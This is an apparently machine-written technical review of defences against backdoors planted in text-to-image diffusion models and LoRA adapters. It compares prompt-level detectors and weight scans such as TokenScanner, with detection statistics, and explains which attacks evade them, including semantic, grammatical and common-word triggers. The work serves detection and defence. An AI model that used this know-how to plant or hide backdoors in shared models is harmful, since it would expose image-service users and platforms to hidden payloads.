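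Of Truong and Le's two losses, the one based on the shift at several steps produced triggers that worked more often (92.8% of the time, compared with 72.9%), while the denoising-consistency loss produced triggers closer to the originals (a distance of 19.3, compared with 29.8). Using one loss after the other produced triggers that worked 93.1% of the time and were 18.3 away from the originals.

Which property matters depends on what the defender wants to do. Any working trigger will reveal the payload. Screening incoming noise might seem to require the true trigger, but a rough copy can be enough. Mo and colleagues reject an input x if it is more probable as noise plus r than as plain noise. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, that means rejecting it when

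rᵀx > ‖r‖² / 2

The average triggered input meets this condition whenever r is closer to the true trigger than an all-zero pattern is. In the BadDiffusion tests, the reconstruction was 20.7 away from the true trigger, or about 0.37 per colour value, and the filter still made no mistakes on clean or triggered noise.

Removing a backdoor is harder, because disabling one working trigger may leave others. In one of An and colleagues' experiments, 20 training updates against the recovered pattern stopped the true trigger from working, but a second search found another pattern that still produced the payload. They had to add ordinary training on clean images to the repair procedure.

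### Why the method does not carry over to text

None of these papers tests the recovery of a text trigger. Mo and colleagues exclude text triggers because they think it is easy to deal with them by cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the model. That seems too optimistic, since VillanDiffusion's text backdoors are in the image network, which cleaning the text encoder would not change.

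Gradient descent is hard to apply to text triggers because it needs inputs that can change by small amounts. The starting noise for a 32 by 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a defender can adjust all of them slightly at once to lower the loss. Tokens such as "cat" and "car" have nothing halfway between them, so a gradient can't lead from one to the other.

A defender could run gradient descent on the text vectors, which are continuous, but the result may not correspond to any string. The nearest real token might not set off the backdoor. Even if it did, it might be only a synonym or fragment of the trigger, since many strings can produce the same effect. This difference between a working trigger and the true one matters more for text, because the defender often wants to know which words to block or warn users about.

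The test for repetitive images is also much less useful for text-to-image models. A pattern that keeps giving the same recognisable picture is suspicious in a model without prompts, but a text-to-image model should give similar pictures every time a prompt names a particular painting. The test can also miss a payload that is a style, because the images may vary as much as they normally would. Later methods for text triggers instead score every token in the vocabulary or search for a prompt that reveals the hidden content.

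## Screening prompts as they are used, from T2IShield to NaviT2I

A service that already has a user's prompt only has to decide whether that prompt contains a trigger, not search for unknown triggers. It can run the model on the prompt and measure how the network responds to the words. Since 2024, researchers have proposed at least eight prompt-level detectors. Most require the model's weights and harmless prompts, but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

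### Triggers that take over the picture

The earliest of these detectors, T2IShield, uses the attention weights. For each token in the prompt, these weights form a map showing which regions of the picture draw on that token. Normally the map for "beach" looks quite different from the map for "glasses". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, found that a trigger makes the maps of the other tokens resemble its own, probably because the model has to suppress the rest of the prompt to produce the payload. Their simpler detector measures how much the maps differ:

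F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map of token i averaged over 50 denoising steps, and M̄ is the mean of all the maps. If the maps are nearly identical, each one is close to the mean and F is small. The detector flags a prompt when F falls below 2.5. A second version computes the covariance matrix of the maps, which measures how they vary together, and passes it to a linear classifier. Training this classifier requires examples of other backdoors, and Wang and colleagues used 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts.

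T2IShield tested both versions on new triggers and payloads. It reports the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger. The simple version scored 95.0% against Rickrolling but 78.0% against VillanDiffusion, where about a third of the prompts it flagged were clean. The covariance version scored 90.8% and 86.9%, respectively. T2IShield can also locate the trigger by cutting a flagged prompt in half, checking which half still gives a similar picture, and repeating until one token remains.

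UFID (2025) applies a related idea to finished images, so it works even on a model whose weights are secret. It makes several altered versions of the prompt, generates an image from each, and measures how similar the images are. If a trigger controls the whole picture, changing the other words should change the image very little.

In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested T2IShield and UFID on eight backdoor settings and found that they work only when the trigger dominates the picture. Against the two-token trigger of VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole image, the covariance version of T2IShield had an AUROC of 98.0% and UFID 99.9%. Their scores fell to 57.8% and 42.7%, close to guessing, against EvilEdit, which only swaps one object for another. The rest of an EvilEdit picture still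 follows the prompt, so the attention maps stay distinct and changing other words in the prompt still alters the image.

BlackMirror (2026) also needs only the outputs, but according to Liu and Zhang it looks for mismatches between the prompt and the image. That should make it better at catching swapped objects, since a zebra doesn't match "beautiful cat" however normal the background looks. It would probably have more trouble with a payload that fits the prompt, such as a particular kind of face when the prompt just asks for a person.

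Methods that judge finished images have to generate the payload before they can detect it, which is slow and, for some payloads, illegal. T2IShield also needs all 50 denoising steps for its attention maps. Wang and colleagues report that it takes about 10 milliseconds per prompt, but that figure can't include those steps. Zhai and colleagues included them in their timing and measured 7.4 seconds for T2IShield and 33 seconds for UFID, which generates four images.

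### How NaviT2I works

Zhai and colleagues propose a faster detector, NaviT2I, which measures how strongly each word of the prompt affects the image network's neurons. They called it *NaviDet* in an earlier version of their paper (2025). They masked single tokens in prompts for four backdoored models and recorded how the share of active neurons changed at each denoising step. Masking a trigger token changed this share more than masking an ordinary word did, and the difference was greatest in the first few steps.

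The early steps settle most of what the picture will show. For an idealised, well-trained model, Zhai and colleagues prove that the network's predictions for two different prompts differ by at most a constant times

(1/α) · exp(−1 / (2σ_t²))

where σ_t is the noise level at step t and α is a positive constant. The exponential is 0.61 when σ_t is 1 but less than 0.000004 when σ_t is 0.2, so the prompt has almost no influence once most of the noise is gone. They also switched prompts partway through generation in two backdoored models. The final picture matched the earlier prompt, even when the later prompt guided more of the 50 steps.

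NaviT2I therefore runs only the first step. Given a prompt c, it lists the K informative tokens, leaving out common function words such as "the" and "of". For each one it makes a copy of the prompt, c_k, in which a padding token replaces token k. It then runs the first denoising step on the original and on every copy, always with the same starting noise, and records the output A_ℓ of each layer ℓ. The change in a layer is the average absolute difference between its outputs:

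δ_ℓ(c, c_k) = ‖A_ℓ(c) − A_ℓ(c_k)‖₁ / n_ℓ

where n_ℓ is the number of outputs. In convolutional layers, which process neighbouring positions together, NaviT2I first averages each channel over the whole picture. Adding up the layers gives the total change, δ(c, c_k).

Masking an important word like "dog" changes the activations a good deal even in a clean model. To allow for this, NaviT2I divides the total change by the distance that the mask moves the text vectors, written T:

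V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖T(c) − T(c_k)‖₂

A high V_k means that the token affects the image network more than its effect on the text vectors would suggest. The score for the whole prompt compares the highest value with the typical one:

S(c) = max(V) / mean(V′)

V′ leaves out every value at or above the 75th percentile, so that a trigger can't inflate the average in the denominator. The defender computes S for a set of clean prompts and flags any new prompt that scores more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean of the clean scores. If the clean scores follow a bell curve, this rule flags about 11.5% of clean prompts.

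Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prompt has six informative tokens with values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The 75th percentile is about 1.18, so V′ contains the first four values, whose mean is 1.0, and the score is 4.0. If the last value were 1.3, the score would be 1.3. If the scores of clean prompts have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold is 1.98, and NaviT2I flags the prompt only in the first case.

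NaviT2I's AUROC averaged 96.3% over the eight settings, compared with 78.0% for the better version of T2IShield. NaviT2I's lowest AUROCs were 85.5% on EvilEdit and 89.7% on the sentence trigger "I like this photo." The EvilEdit figure may be somewhat too high, because the only triggered prompts in the test were those that produced the payload. Zhai and colleagues used captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. These have about six informative tokens each, so NaviT2I needed seven single-step runs, or 1.2 seconds, per prompt.

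Zhai and colleagues also tried to train a backdoor triggered by a biblical writing style instead of particular words. It produced the payload for 28.5% of triggered prompts and 16.3% of clean ones, so they did not count it as a successful attack or report a detection score. They suspected that image networks are poor at detecting such patterns. Other attackers have since put backdoors with grammatical triggers in the text encoder, where they work much better.

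### Other signals inside the network

GrainPS (2025) examines the words around the trigger. A trigger can disturb the cross-attention keys and values of an object word such as "cat", so they no longer match the word's meaning. GrainPS measures this mismatch by comparing the object word's keys and values for similarity. It gives only a yes or no for each prompt, so it has no AUROC. In Liu and Zhang's tests, it flagged an average of 36.9% of triggered prompts and 11.1% of clean ones. It did much better on VillanDiffusion's two-token trigger, flagging 94.0% of prompts that contained it.

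The T2IShield team later developed dynamic attention analysis (DAA), which tracks how attention maps change over time instead of averaging the maps. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* that triggers disrupt how attention to the end-of-prompt marker develops during denoising. DAA-I analyses each token's map separately, while DAA-S also models how the maps affect each other. Li, Li and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 79.5% for DAA-I and 86.0% for DAA-S.

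Li and colleagues' own detector, SET, deliberately disturbs the attention and measures the response. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

R(λ) = softmax(λ · QKᵀ / √d) · V

With λ = 1 the layer works normally. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, which normally give them 73% and 27% of the weight. Setting λ to 0.2 makes the split almost even, at 55% and 45%, while setting it to 10 gives the first token almost all of the weight. SET tries five factors between 0.2 and 20 in the first five denoising steps and records how far the output of selected layers moves from normal. A small neural network, trained on 1,000 clean prompts, turns these measurements into a point so that clean prompts cluster around a centre. SET flags any prompt whose point lies outside a learned radius.

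Measuring distance from normal means the defender doesn't have to guess which way a trigger will shift the response. Li and colleagues show that the direction depends on the attack. They also prove that for λ close to 1, the average shift is about Γ(λ − 1)², so clean and triggered prompts are separable if their values of Γ differ. But they assume this difference rather than prove it, and most of SET's factors are far from 1, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

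In those experiments SET had an average AUROC of 95.1% over five attacks, ahead of NaviT2I at 85.0%. Its largest lead over NaviT2I was on *Trigger without Trace* (IBA), an attack that uses a sentence's grammatical structure as its trigger. SET scored 92.9% and NaviT2I 54.9%, but SET classified only 64.9% of prompts correctly in this test. It usually ranked triggered prompts above clean ones, but the radius it had learned from clean prompts was a poor threshold for separating the two.

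The covariance version of T2IShield had an AUROC of 5.5% on the same attack, which means that it nearly always rated triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 94.5%, but the detector would then miss Rickrolling, on which it scored 99.9% without the reversal, and a defender has no way of knowing in advance which attack to expect.

SET's results depend heavily on its settings. Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time and found that the average AUROC fell from 95.1% to 61.8% with 800 clean training prompts and to 44.5% with 1,200. Using denoising steps other than the default first five gave averages between 14.3% and 68.3%. The drops on both sides of the default suggest that the settings fit these particular attacks, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor couldn't tune them that way.

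*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of learning what is normal to the whole generation process. The method summarises the attention, the unfinished image and the predicted noise at each step, and trains a model on clean prompts to predict the next step's summary. Large prediction errors count as evidence of a trigger. To find the trigger, the method replaces each word in turn with words that carry little meaning and checks how far the error drops.

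### The comparison of September 2026

Liu and Zhang ran the broadest comparison so far, with 15 settings from 10 attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DreamShaper 8, a model from the same family. Six settings used backdoored LoRA adapters and the other nine used complete models. They set every detector's threshold with the same 1,000 clean prompts, then tested the detectors on each model with the same 500 triggered and 500 clean prompts. They also tested their own score, which rates each word in the prompt by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to it.

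| Method | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC in any setting | Mean TPR | Mean FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based score | 99.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% | 3.7% |
| NaviT2I | 86.8% | 50.0% | 68.1% | 10.3% |
| SET | 79.5% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 8.4% |
| DAA-S | 64.3% | 17.5% | 18.0% | 5.4% |
| DAA-I | 62.9% | 17.4% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| GrainPS | – | – | 36.9% | 11.1% |

NaviT2I did worst on PoisonLoRA with a common keyword as its trigger, flagging 4.2% of the triggered prompts and 7.6% of the clean ones. Its AUROC was 50.0% with the common keyword and 81.8% with a secret one. One possible reason is that a common word also has an ordinary role in the prompt, so masking it moves the text vectors a long way, and dividing by that distance cancels the signal.

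Semantic triggers, which depend on a prompt's meaning instead of a fixed string, were also hard to detect. Against SemBD, an attack of this type, NaviT2I flagged 27.6% of triggered prompts and GrainPS 2.4%. NaviT2I's score relies on one token standing out from the rest. If several words carry the meaning together, masking any one of them may change little, or they may all matter about equally. In both cases, the ratio of the highest value to the typical one stays low. DAA-S separated these prompts from clean ones better, with an AUROC of 91.6%, but flagged only 35.0% of them at its chosen threshold.

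Ordinary trigger words don't always defeat activation methods, though. On MasqLoRA's artistic-style adapters, whose triggers are adjectives, NaviT2I flagged 94.6% of triggered prompts and GrainPS 89.0%, compared with 75.6% for the weight-based score. The activation words in the clean prompts lower the weight-based score's detection rate here.

For the complete models, Liu and Zhang's score used the weights of the matching clean base model, which NaviT2I and SET do not need. Because Liu and Zhang designed one of the methods they compared and ran the others themselves, their ranking needs independent confirmation. The next table shows each method's average AUROC in three papers. In each paper, its own method scores highest.

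| Method | Zhai and colleagues (8 settings) | Li and colleagues (5 settings) | Liu and Zhang (15 settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simple version | 66.2% | 64.5% | – |
| T2IShield, covariance version | 78.0% | 69.3% | – |
| UFID | 69.3% | 45.7% | – |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| DAA-I | – | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| DAA-S | – | 86.0% | 64.3% |
| SET | – | 95.1% | 79.5% |
| Weight-based score | – | – | 99.3% |

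Some of these differences come from the choice of attacks, but papers also report different scores for the same detector on the same attack. On EvilEdit, SET scored 83.4% in its own paper and 64.1% in Liu and Zhang's. Zhai and colleagues measured 62.1% and 70.7% for the covariance version of T2IShield on two forms of BadT2I, while Li and colleagues measured 99.8% on BadT2I. Training details of the backdoored models or small differences in how each team ran the detectors could explain gaps this large.

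The most trustworthy results are those that rival teams both obtained. Two competitors put NaviT2I's average at 85% to 87%, about ten points below the figure in its own paper. Li and colleagues, like Liu and Zhang, rank SET first against *Trigger without Trace*, followed by DAA-S, DAA-I and NaviT2I. SET therefore probably has an advantage when the trigger is a grammatical structure, even though it scored below NaviT2I on average in Liu and Zhang's tests.

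### Why screening cannot clear an adapter

Prompt-level detectors can only catch a backdoor when someone enters its trigger. If the trigger is rare, a platform could run NaviT2I on thousands of ordinary prompts without detecting a backdoored adapter, and any prompts it flagged would be false alarms. The platform therefore can't rely on a lack of alarms when deciding whether to host the file.

Screening also helps only people who want it. It can protect a customer of an image service who types a trigger by accident, but someone who downloads an adapter for its hidden content and runs it at home has no reason to install a detector or act on its results.

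NaviT2I and GrainPS can miss a backdoor even when the prompt contains its trigger. Liu and Zhang tested both on 1,680 adapters, using one prompt for each. For backdoored adapters, the prompt contained the true trigger. NaviT2I flagged 73.1% of the backdoored adapters and 26.1% of the clean ones, while GrainPS flagged 59.9% and 18.5%, respectively. When the trigger was a common keyword, NaviT2I caught only two of 120 backdoored adapters (1.7%).

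## Scanning the whole vocabulary for a trigger with TokenScanner

TokenScanner, a model-level detector that Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, needs no triggered prompt. It measures how strongly an adapter's weights respond to every token in the text encoder's vocabulary. It then classifies the adapter as backdoored or clean and ranks the tokens that may belong to the trigger. The scan is feasible because CLIP's vocabulary has only about 49,400 entries, whereas there are too many possible phrases to test them all.

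### How training writes a trigger into the weights

The method relies on the same property of linear layers as the one-direction model: each training example adds to the weights the product of an error signal e, which is the desired change in the layer's output, and the layer's input x. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, spell out what this means for the finished layer, a result that goes back to the 1960s. After T inputs, the weight change is

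ΔW = e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

and the response to any text vector h is

ΔWh = e₁(x₁ᵀh) + e₂(x₂ᵀh) + … + e_T(x_Tᵀh)

In words, the layer compares h with every input it received during training and adds up the error signals from training, each weighted by how closely its input matches h. Irie and colleagues point out that this sum discards nothing, and that an input at right angles to all the training inputs gets no learned response. They used the formula to trace the outputs of small image classifiers and language models back to individual training examples. TokenScanner doesn't have the training examples, so it guesses the inputs by trying one token after another until the response is large.

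Now suppose that a trigger appears in a share p of N training prompts. Write μ for the part of its text vector that stays the same from prompt to prompt, and ē for the average error signal in the triggered examples. About pN terms of the sum then contain μ, and the response to it is roughly

‖ΔWμ‖ ≈ pN · ‖μ‖² · ‖ē‖

Liu and Zhang's central observation is that trigger tokens with a higher exposure p, the share of training prompts that contain them, tend to produce stronger responses than unrelated tokens. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, for example, 30% of the training samples contained the trigger, so "cool" had an exposure of about 30% in an adapter with the trigger "cool car".

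For the trigger to come first, its error signals have to point in similar directions, because a word like "a" may occur in every prompt and so have higher exposure. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with an error signal of length 1. If the trigger is in 30% of them, its 300 signals all point towards the same payload and add up to about 300. The word "a" has 1,000 signals, but if these point in unrelated directions they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √1,000, or 32. With an exposure of 3%, the trigger's total would be only 30 and the scan could easily miss it, although a backdoor trained on so few examples might not work reliably either.

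A benign adapter's activation word also meets both conditions, because it appears in most of the captions and the examples all train the model to produce the same subject.

The sum is exact only for plain gradient descent. Most people train adapters with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each entry of the update separately and so somewhat distort the stored inputs.

### What the adapter format does to the signal

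LoRA adds a distortion of its own. He and Fan (2026), in *LoRA-GA²*, describe an adapter as a compressed record of the gradients that full fine-tuning would have used. For small updates, they write the weight change as

ΔW ≈ −η(α/r)² · (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T) · A₀ᵀA₀

Here η is the learning rate, α a scaling constant, r the rank, G_t the gradient of the full matrix at step t, and A₀ the adapter's matrix A before training, which is normally random. Ignoring constants, each comparison x_tᵀh in the earlier formula becomes (A₀x_t)ᵀ(A₀h). In a rank-16 adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5, A₀ reduces a text vector from 768 numbers to 16 before the comparison, so two unrelated tokens may look alike.

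If a token's vector is as long as the trigger's and at right angles to it, the token's response as a fraction of the trigger's is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√16, or 0.25. About one such token in 16,000 has a response, positive or negative, larger in size than the trigger's. In a vocabulary of 49,400 tokens, about three irrelevant tokens would therefore respond more strongly than the trigger in any one layer.

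But each layer has its own random A₀, so the irrelevant tokens that respond strongly by chance differ from layer to layer. TokenScanner takes the median over the layers, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 1% chance that any irrelevant token reaches half of the trigger's response in at least eight of them. Real adapters don't fully meet these assumptions, because A changes during training and the text vectors of real words are rarely at right angles. Still, the estimate shows how a scan can recover a trigger even though the random start adds noise to the trigger side of each matrix, as Africa and colleagues found.

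Qiu and colleagues, whose method searches for whole prompts, make much the same assumption as Liu and Zhang. They expect an adapter's main subject to leave more evidence in the leading input directions than incidental content does, because the relevant training examples all share that subject. For a backdoor, this assumption works best if triggered examples make up a good part of the training set.

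### How the scan works

TokenScanner first puts each token into four fixed prompt templates, so that the result depends less on any one context. It then runs the base model's text encoder on these prompts. The scan never runs the image network, so it generates no pictures.

For every cross-attention layer, TokenScanner then multiplies the adapter's key response by its value response, and takes the median over the layers:

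S_image = median over layers of ‖ΔW_K h‖ · ‖ΔW_V h‖

The product favours tokens for which the adapter has changed both the key and the value. A token with responses of 4 and 4 scores 16, while one with 7 and 1 scores only 7, although both pairs add up to 8. However, if an adapter changes only the keys or only the values, every token scores zero.

A second score covers backdoors in the text encoder. It measures how far the adapter moves the token's text vector:

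S_text = ‖h_adapter − h‖

The scan needs both scores because some attacks change only one of the two networks. MasqLoRA changes both, and its image network learned from the altered text vectors. S_image uses the base model's slightly different vectors, so the largest response in the image network may not fall exactly on the trigger. S_text doesn't have this problem.

To judge the adapter as a whole from its token scores, Liu and Zhang compare the five highest with the 20 highest. A high ratio means that a few tokens stand out sharply, as we would expect if training had singled them out.

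The ratios from the image network and the text encoder are on different scales, so TokenScanner converts them into percentiles using a set of reference adapters that the defender believes to be harmless. An adapter is at the 90th percentile if 90% of the reference adapters have lower ratios, and TokenScanner flags it if it scores above that point. It will therefore flag about 10% of clean adapters, provided that they resemble the reference set.

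A scan took between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Four templates and 49,400 tokens make nearly 200,000 short prompts, but the base model's text vectors are the same for every adapter, so a platform can compute them once and store them. The prompts need to be encoded again only for adapters that alter the text encoder, which probably explains much of the range in scan times. Even at the slower speed, a platform could scan thousands of uploads a day on a single graphics card.

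### Detection and trigger recovery in 1,680 adapters

Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on 840 backdoored adapters across seven settings and 840 harmless adapters made by real users. The AUROC was 95.96%. At the chosen threshold, TokenScanner flagged 811 of the backdoored adapters (96.55%) and 92 of the harmless ones (10.95%). The false positive rate is close to the 10% the threshold should give, which suggests the reference adapters were a fair sample of the public ones.

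TokenScanner ranked a true trigger token first in 89.40% of the 840 backdoored adapters and in the top five in 99.40%, or all but five of them. Five tokens drawn at random would include a given token about once in 10,000 attempts. The ranking can also reveal the trigger in an adapter that TokenScanner fails to flag. TokenScanner missed 29 backdoored adapters at the threshold, but at least 24 of them had a trigger token in the top five.

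TokenScanner ranked the true token first in every adapter whose trigger was a secret keyword or a look-alike character. For common keywords and adjectives, it did so in 74% to 83% of adapters, depending on the setting. This fits the earlier prediction that a word is harder to identify when it has many closely related words.

Exposure may also make adjective triggers harder to find. In the "cool car" example of Lyu and colleagues, the harmless training prompts contain "car" and the triggered ones contain "cool car". If all the prompts follow this pattern, "car" has an exposure of 100%, while "cool" has 30%. "Car", which the download page already advertises, can then outrank "cool", and an auditor who looks only at the first candidate would miss the trigger.

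The tokens ranked second to fifth are therefore worth checking even when the first has an innocent explanation. For an adapter that openly draws cars, an auditor would expect "car", "cars" and perhaps some makes of car near the top. An unrelated adjective among them is harder to explain, particularly if it doesn't appear in the maker's description or sample prompts.

### Neighbouring tokens

Most high-ranked candidates that are not part of the trigger are close to it in the text encoder's vector space. Liu and Zhang found that these candidates often resemble the trigger in meaning, spelling or grammatical form. Most can also produce the payload, so Liu and Zhang concluded that a backdoor affects a whole region of tokens, not just the exact trigger. The one-direction model predicts this, because an adapter responds to any word that overlaps with the cue, even one that never appeared in the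 training prompts.

Lyu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the attacker's side. They compare a low-rank change to a low-pass filter, which lets slow variations through and removes abrupt ones. An adapter can easily shift neighbouring words in the same direction, but it can't easily shift one word very differently from those around it. This is why standard LoRA training mostly failed to produce the "cool car" backdoor.

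Hit@1 counts a synonym in first place as a miss, but an auditor can still confirm the backdoor if that synonym produces the payload. Hit@1 therefore understates how useful the list is for common words. However, an auditor who wants to block the trigger in a running service needs the exact word, since a filter for "fashionable" would let "fashion" through.

The scoring rule for longer triggers counts any one token as a hit, which makes the results look better than they are. Most fragments in the experiments could produce the payload by themselves, so finding one was usually enough to confirm a backdoor, though not to recover its full trigger. Other backdoors may respond only to the complete string, and a fragment would then suggest a backdoor without confirming it.

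### When the peak is too broad

The ratio divides the average score of the top five tokens by that of the top 20, and it relies on only a few tokens scoring high. The following example shows what happens when many do, using invented scores of 10 for tokens inside the peak and 2 for all others.

| Tokens in the peak | Average of top 5 | Average of top 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
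| 1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 900 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The ratio is highest when the peak contains exactly five tokens. A single token gives a lower ratio because the average in the numerator also includes four ordinary scores. With 900 tokens in the peak, the ratio is the same as with none, even though the adapter responds very strongly to a large part of the vocabulary.

This is why detection was worse for the trigger "pass=9071". In tests on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two newer image models, more than 900 tokens had high scores with this trigger. When Liu and Zhang compared the top 1,000 scores with the top 4,000 instead, the true positive rate returned to 100%. In the invented example, the same change raises the ratio from 1.0 to 2.4.

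The repair worked, but Liu and Zhang knew there was a backdoor to find. A defender looking at an unfamiliar adapter would not know whether to use a setting of 5 or 1,000. Running the scan with both takes little compute, but it gives every clean adapter two chances to be flagged. If each setting flags 10% of clean adapters, the two together flag between 10% and 20%, depending on how many of the same adapters both flag.

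Liu and Zhang picked five because it gave the best trade-off on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model behind their main results, and they expect the right number to vary with the tokenizer and the architecture. The default still did well on the newer models in every other case they tried. When the trigger was "sks" or the Cyrillic or Greek letter o, TokenScanner detected all the backdoored adapters at a false positive rate of 10%, and a trigger token was always among the top five. These triggers are all rare strings, so it is unclear how the scan would do on a common word in Hunyuan-DiT or SANA, where a word's neighbourhood may be larger or smaller than in CLIP.

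### The size of the training set

TokenScanner did worst on VillanDiffusion, detecting only 80% of the adapters made with that attack. Each setting had 120 adapters, so it missed 24 VillanDiffusion adapters, out of 29 misses in the whole experiment. Without VillanDiffusion, the true positive rate would have been about 99%.

TokenScanner detected all the VillanDiffusion adapters when Liu and Zhang instead scored each adapter by its highest token score, or by the average of its five highest. They rejected both alternatives because these scores grow with the amount of training data, and the VillanDiffusion adapters were trained on far more data than the public adapters. A detector that relies on these scores may only be detecting large training sets, in which case it would flag harmless adapters trained on many images and miss backdoored ones trained on few.

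This shortcut comes from the derivation, in which the response to a token is roughly proportional to pN, the number of training examples that contain it. Doubling the amount of training while keeping the proportions the same raises all the token scores together, including the highest. A ratio of scores stays about the same because the common factor cancels. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, since error signals get smaller as the adapter learns, and Liu and Zhang claim only that the ratio is less sensitive to training size.

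The 80% figure is thus more believable, even though it is worse. It also fits another of the paper's tests, where no clean adapters trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones were flagged. It is less clear why the ratio misses a fifth of the VillanDiffusion adapters. A long training run may have raised the scores of many neighbouring tokens along with the trigger's, which would flatten the peak as in the table above.

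### Triggers beyond the reach of a token scan

Liu and Zhang did not test longer style phrases at model level, so the 74% to 83% for common keywords and adjectives can't be assumed to hold for a trigger like "in the manner of an old postcard". Each word of such a phrase has the same exposure as the phrase itself, which helps the scan. But if the payload depends on several of the words together, each may produce only a moderate response when it is alone in a template. Some of the words, such as "in" and "of", also occur in the harmless training prompts, where their error signals point in other directions.

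A trigger that depends on a combination of words is even harder to find. If neither "beautiful" nor "cat" does anything alone, a scan that inserts one token at a time might find two mildly raised scores or nothing. The prompt-level version of the method avoids this difficulty because it scores each word in the prompt that the user typed. The vocabulary scan also assumes that there is a particular token to find, which isn't true of grammatical patterns and other triggers without a fixed string. The prompt-level version's strong results on such triggers are therefore weak evidence of how the vocabulary scan would perform.

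TokenScanner can skip image generation because the text vectors in Stable Diffusion enter every cross-attention layer unchanged. In FLUX, text and image vectors influence each other from one layer to the next. After the first such layer, the text vectors depend on the unfinished image, so a defender can no longer compute a token's response from the weights and the text encoder alone. A scan of FLUX adapters would have to be limited to the first layer or run part of the image network.

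### From candidates to a payload

TokenScanner's list contains no information about the payload. A defender who sees "sks" at the top knows which word to try, but not whether it produces a logo, a face or a particular dog, because both scores are lengths. ‖ΔW_V h‖ measures how much the adapter adds to the value, but not the direction of the addition, which would indicate the kind of content.

To learn more, the auditor has to generate images from each candidate with and without the adapter, using the same starting noise so that any difference comes from the adapter. Each candidate should appear alone and also next to the adapter's advertised subject or style, since "cool" may do nothing until "car" follows it. One image per prompt isn't enough, because even the correct trigger can fail. With MasqLoRA's "high-quality" trigger at its least reliable, four independent images would all miss the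 payload about 0.4% of the time. Testing five candidates with two prompts each and four images per prompt, both with and without the adapter, takes 80 images, which a modern graphics card can produce in a few minutes. Scans of clean adapters also return five top candidates, but these will usually produce the advertised subject.

If generating the payload would be a crime, the auditor can't take this step, and TokenScanner provides only a list of suspicious tokens. For a backdoor in the text encoder, the auditor may still be able to identify the payload without generating an image. Lyu and colleagues designed MasqLoRA so that the trigger's altered text vector nearly coincides with the base model's vector for the payload, such as "cat". Comparing the altered vector with those of ordinary words might therefore reveal the payload's name. This method doesn't work for a backdoor in the image network,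 because the network's output directions don't correspond to words.

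## Reading the payload from the weights in the UK AI Security Institute's study

In July 2026 Africa and colleagues published a method for identifying the payload instead of the trigger, without generating an image.

The researchers avoided images because of the law. The UK AI Security Institute's policy statement, *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, says that UK law prohibited creating or possessing child sexual abuse material in any context, so developers and child-protection groups couldn't test directly whether a model would produce it. Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* reports that US law prohibits generating it regardless of intent. The UK has since provided for exceptions in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act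 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Act lets ministers authorise selected organisations to possess image generators that produce this material, for purposes such as testing. Even an authorised tester would need the right prompt, and *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) points out that the prompts that reveal the content may be obfuscated.

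Of the harmless stand-ins that Africa and colleagues used, the closest to the real target was the apparent age of people in synthetic portraits.

### Turning an adapter into a list of numbers

Africa and colleagues compute the leading left singular direction of ΔW for the value matrix in each of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 16 cross-attention layers. This is the output direction that the adapter adds most strongly. The layers have 320, 640 or 1,280 outputs, so joining the 16 directions end to end gives a list of 12,480 numbers, which they call u₁.

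The low rank of an adapter makes the calculation cheap. A standard method called QR factorisation splits each thin matrix into a part with perpendicular columns of length one (Q) and a small square part (R):

B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, so ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

For a rank-16 adapter, the matrix in brackets is only 16 by 16. Multiplying its left singular directions by Q_B gives those of ΔW, so an ordinary processor can compute them without forming the full matrix.

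Reversing both u and v leaves σuvᵀ unchanged, so a direction and its opposite describe the same piece of ΔW. Africa and colleagues therefore align the signs before comparing adapters. They then train a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, on u₁. For each category, logistic regression multiplies each number in u₁ by a weight and adds up the results.

### Why the left direction points to the payload

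In the one-direction model, ΔW = γwaᵀ, the leading left direction is the direction of w. Rescaling the adapter or picking a different trigger word doesn't change it.

Real adapters are messier. Africa and colleagues write the weight change as one dominant piece of strength τ plus a remainder, ΔW = τuvᵀ + R, and prove a limit on the angle θ between u and the direction they actually compute:

sin θ ≤ ‖R‖ / (τ − ‖R‖)

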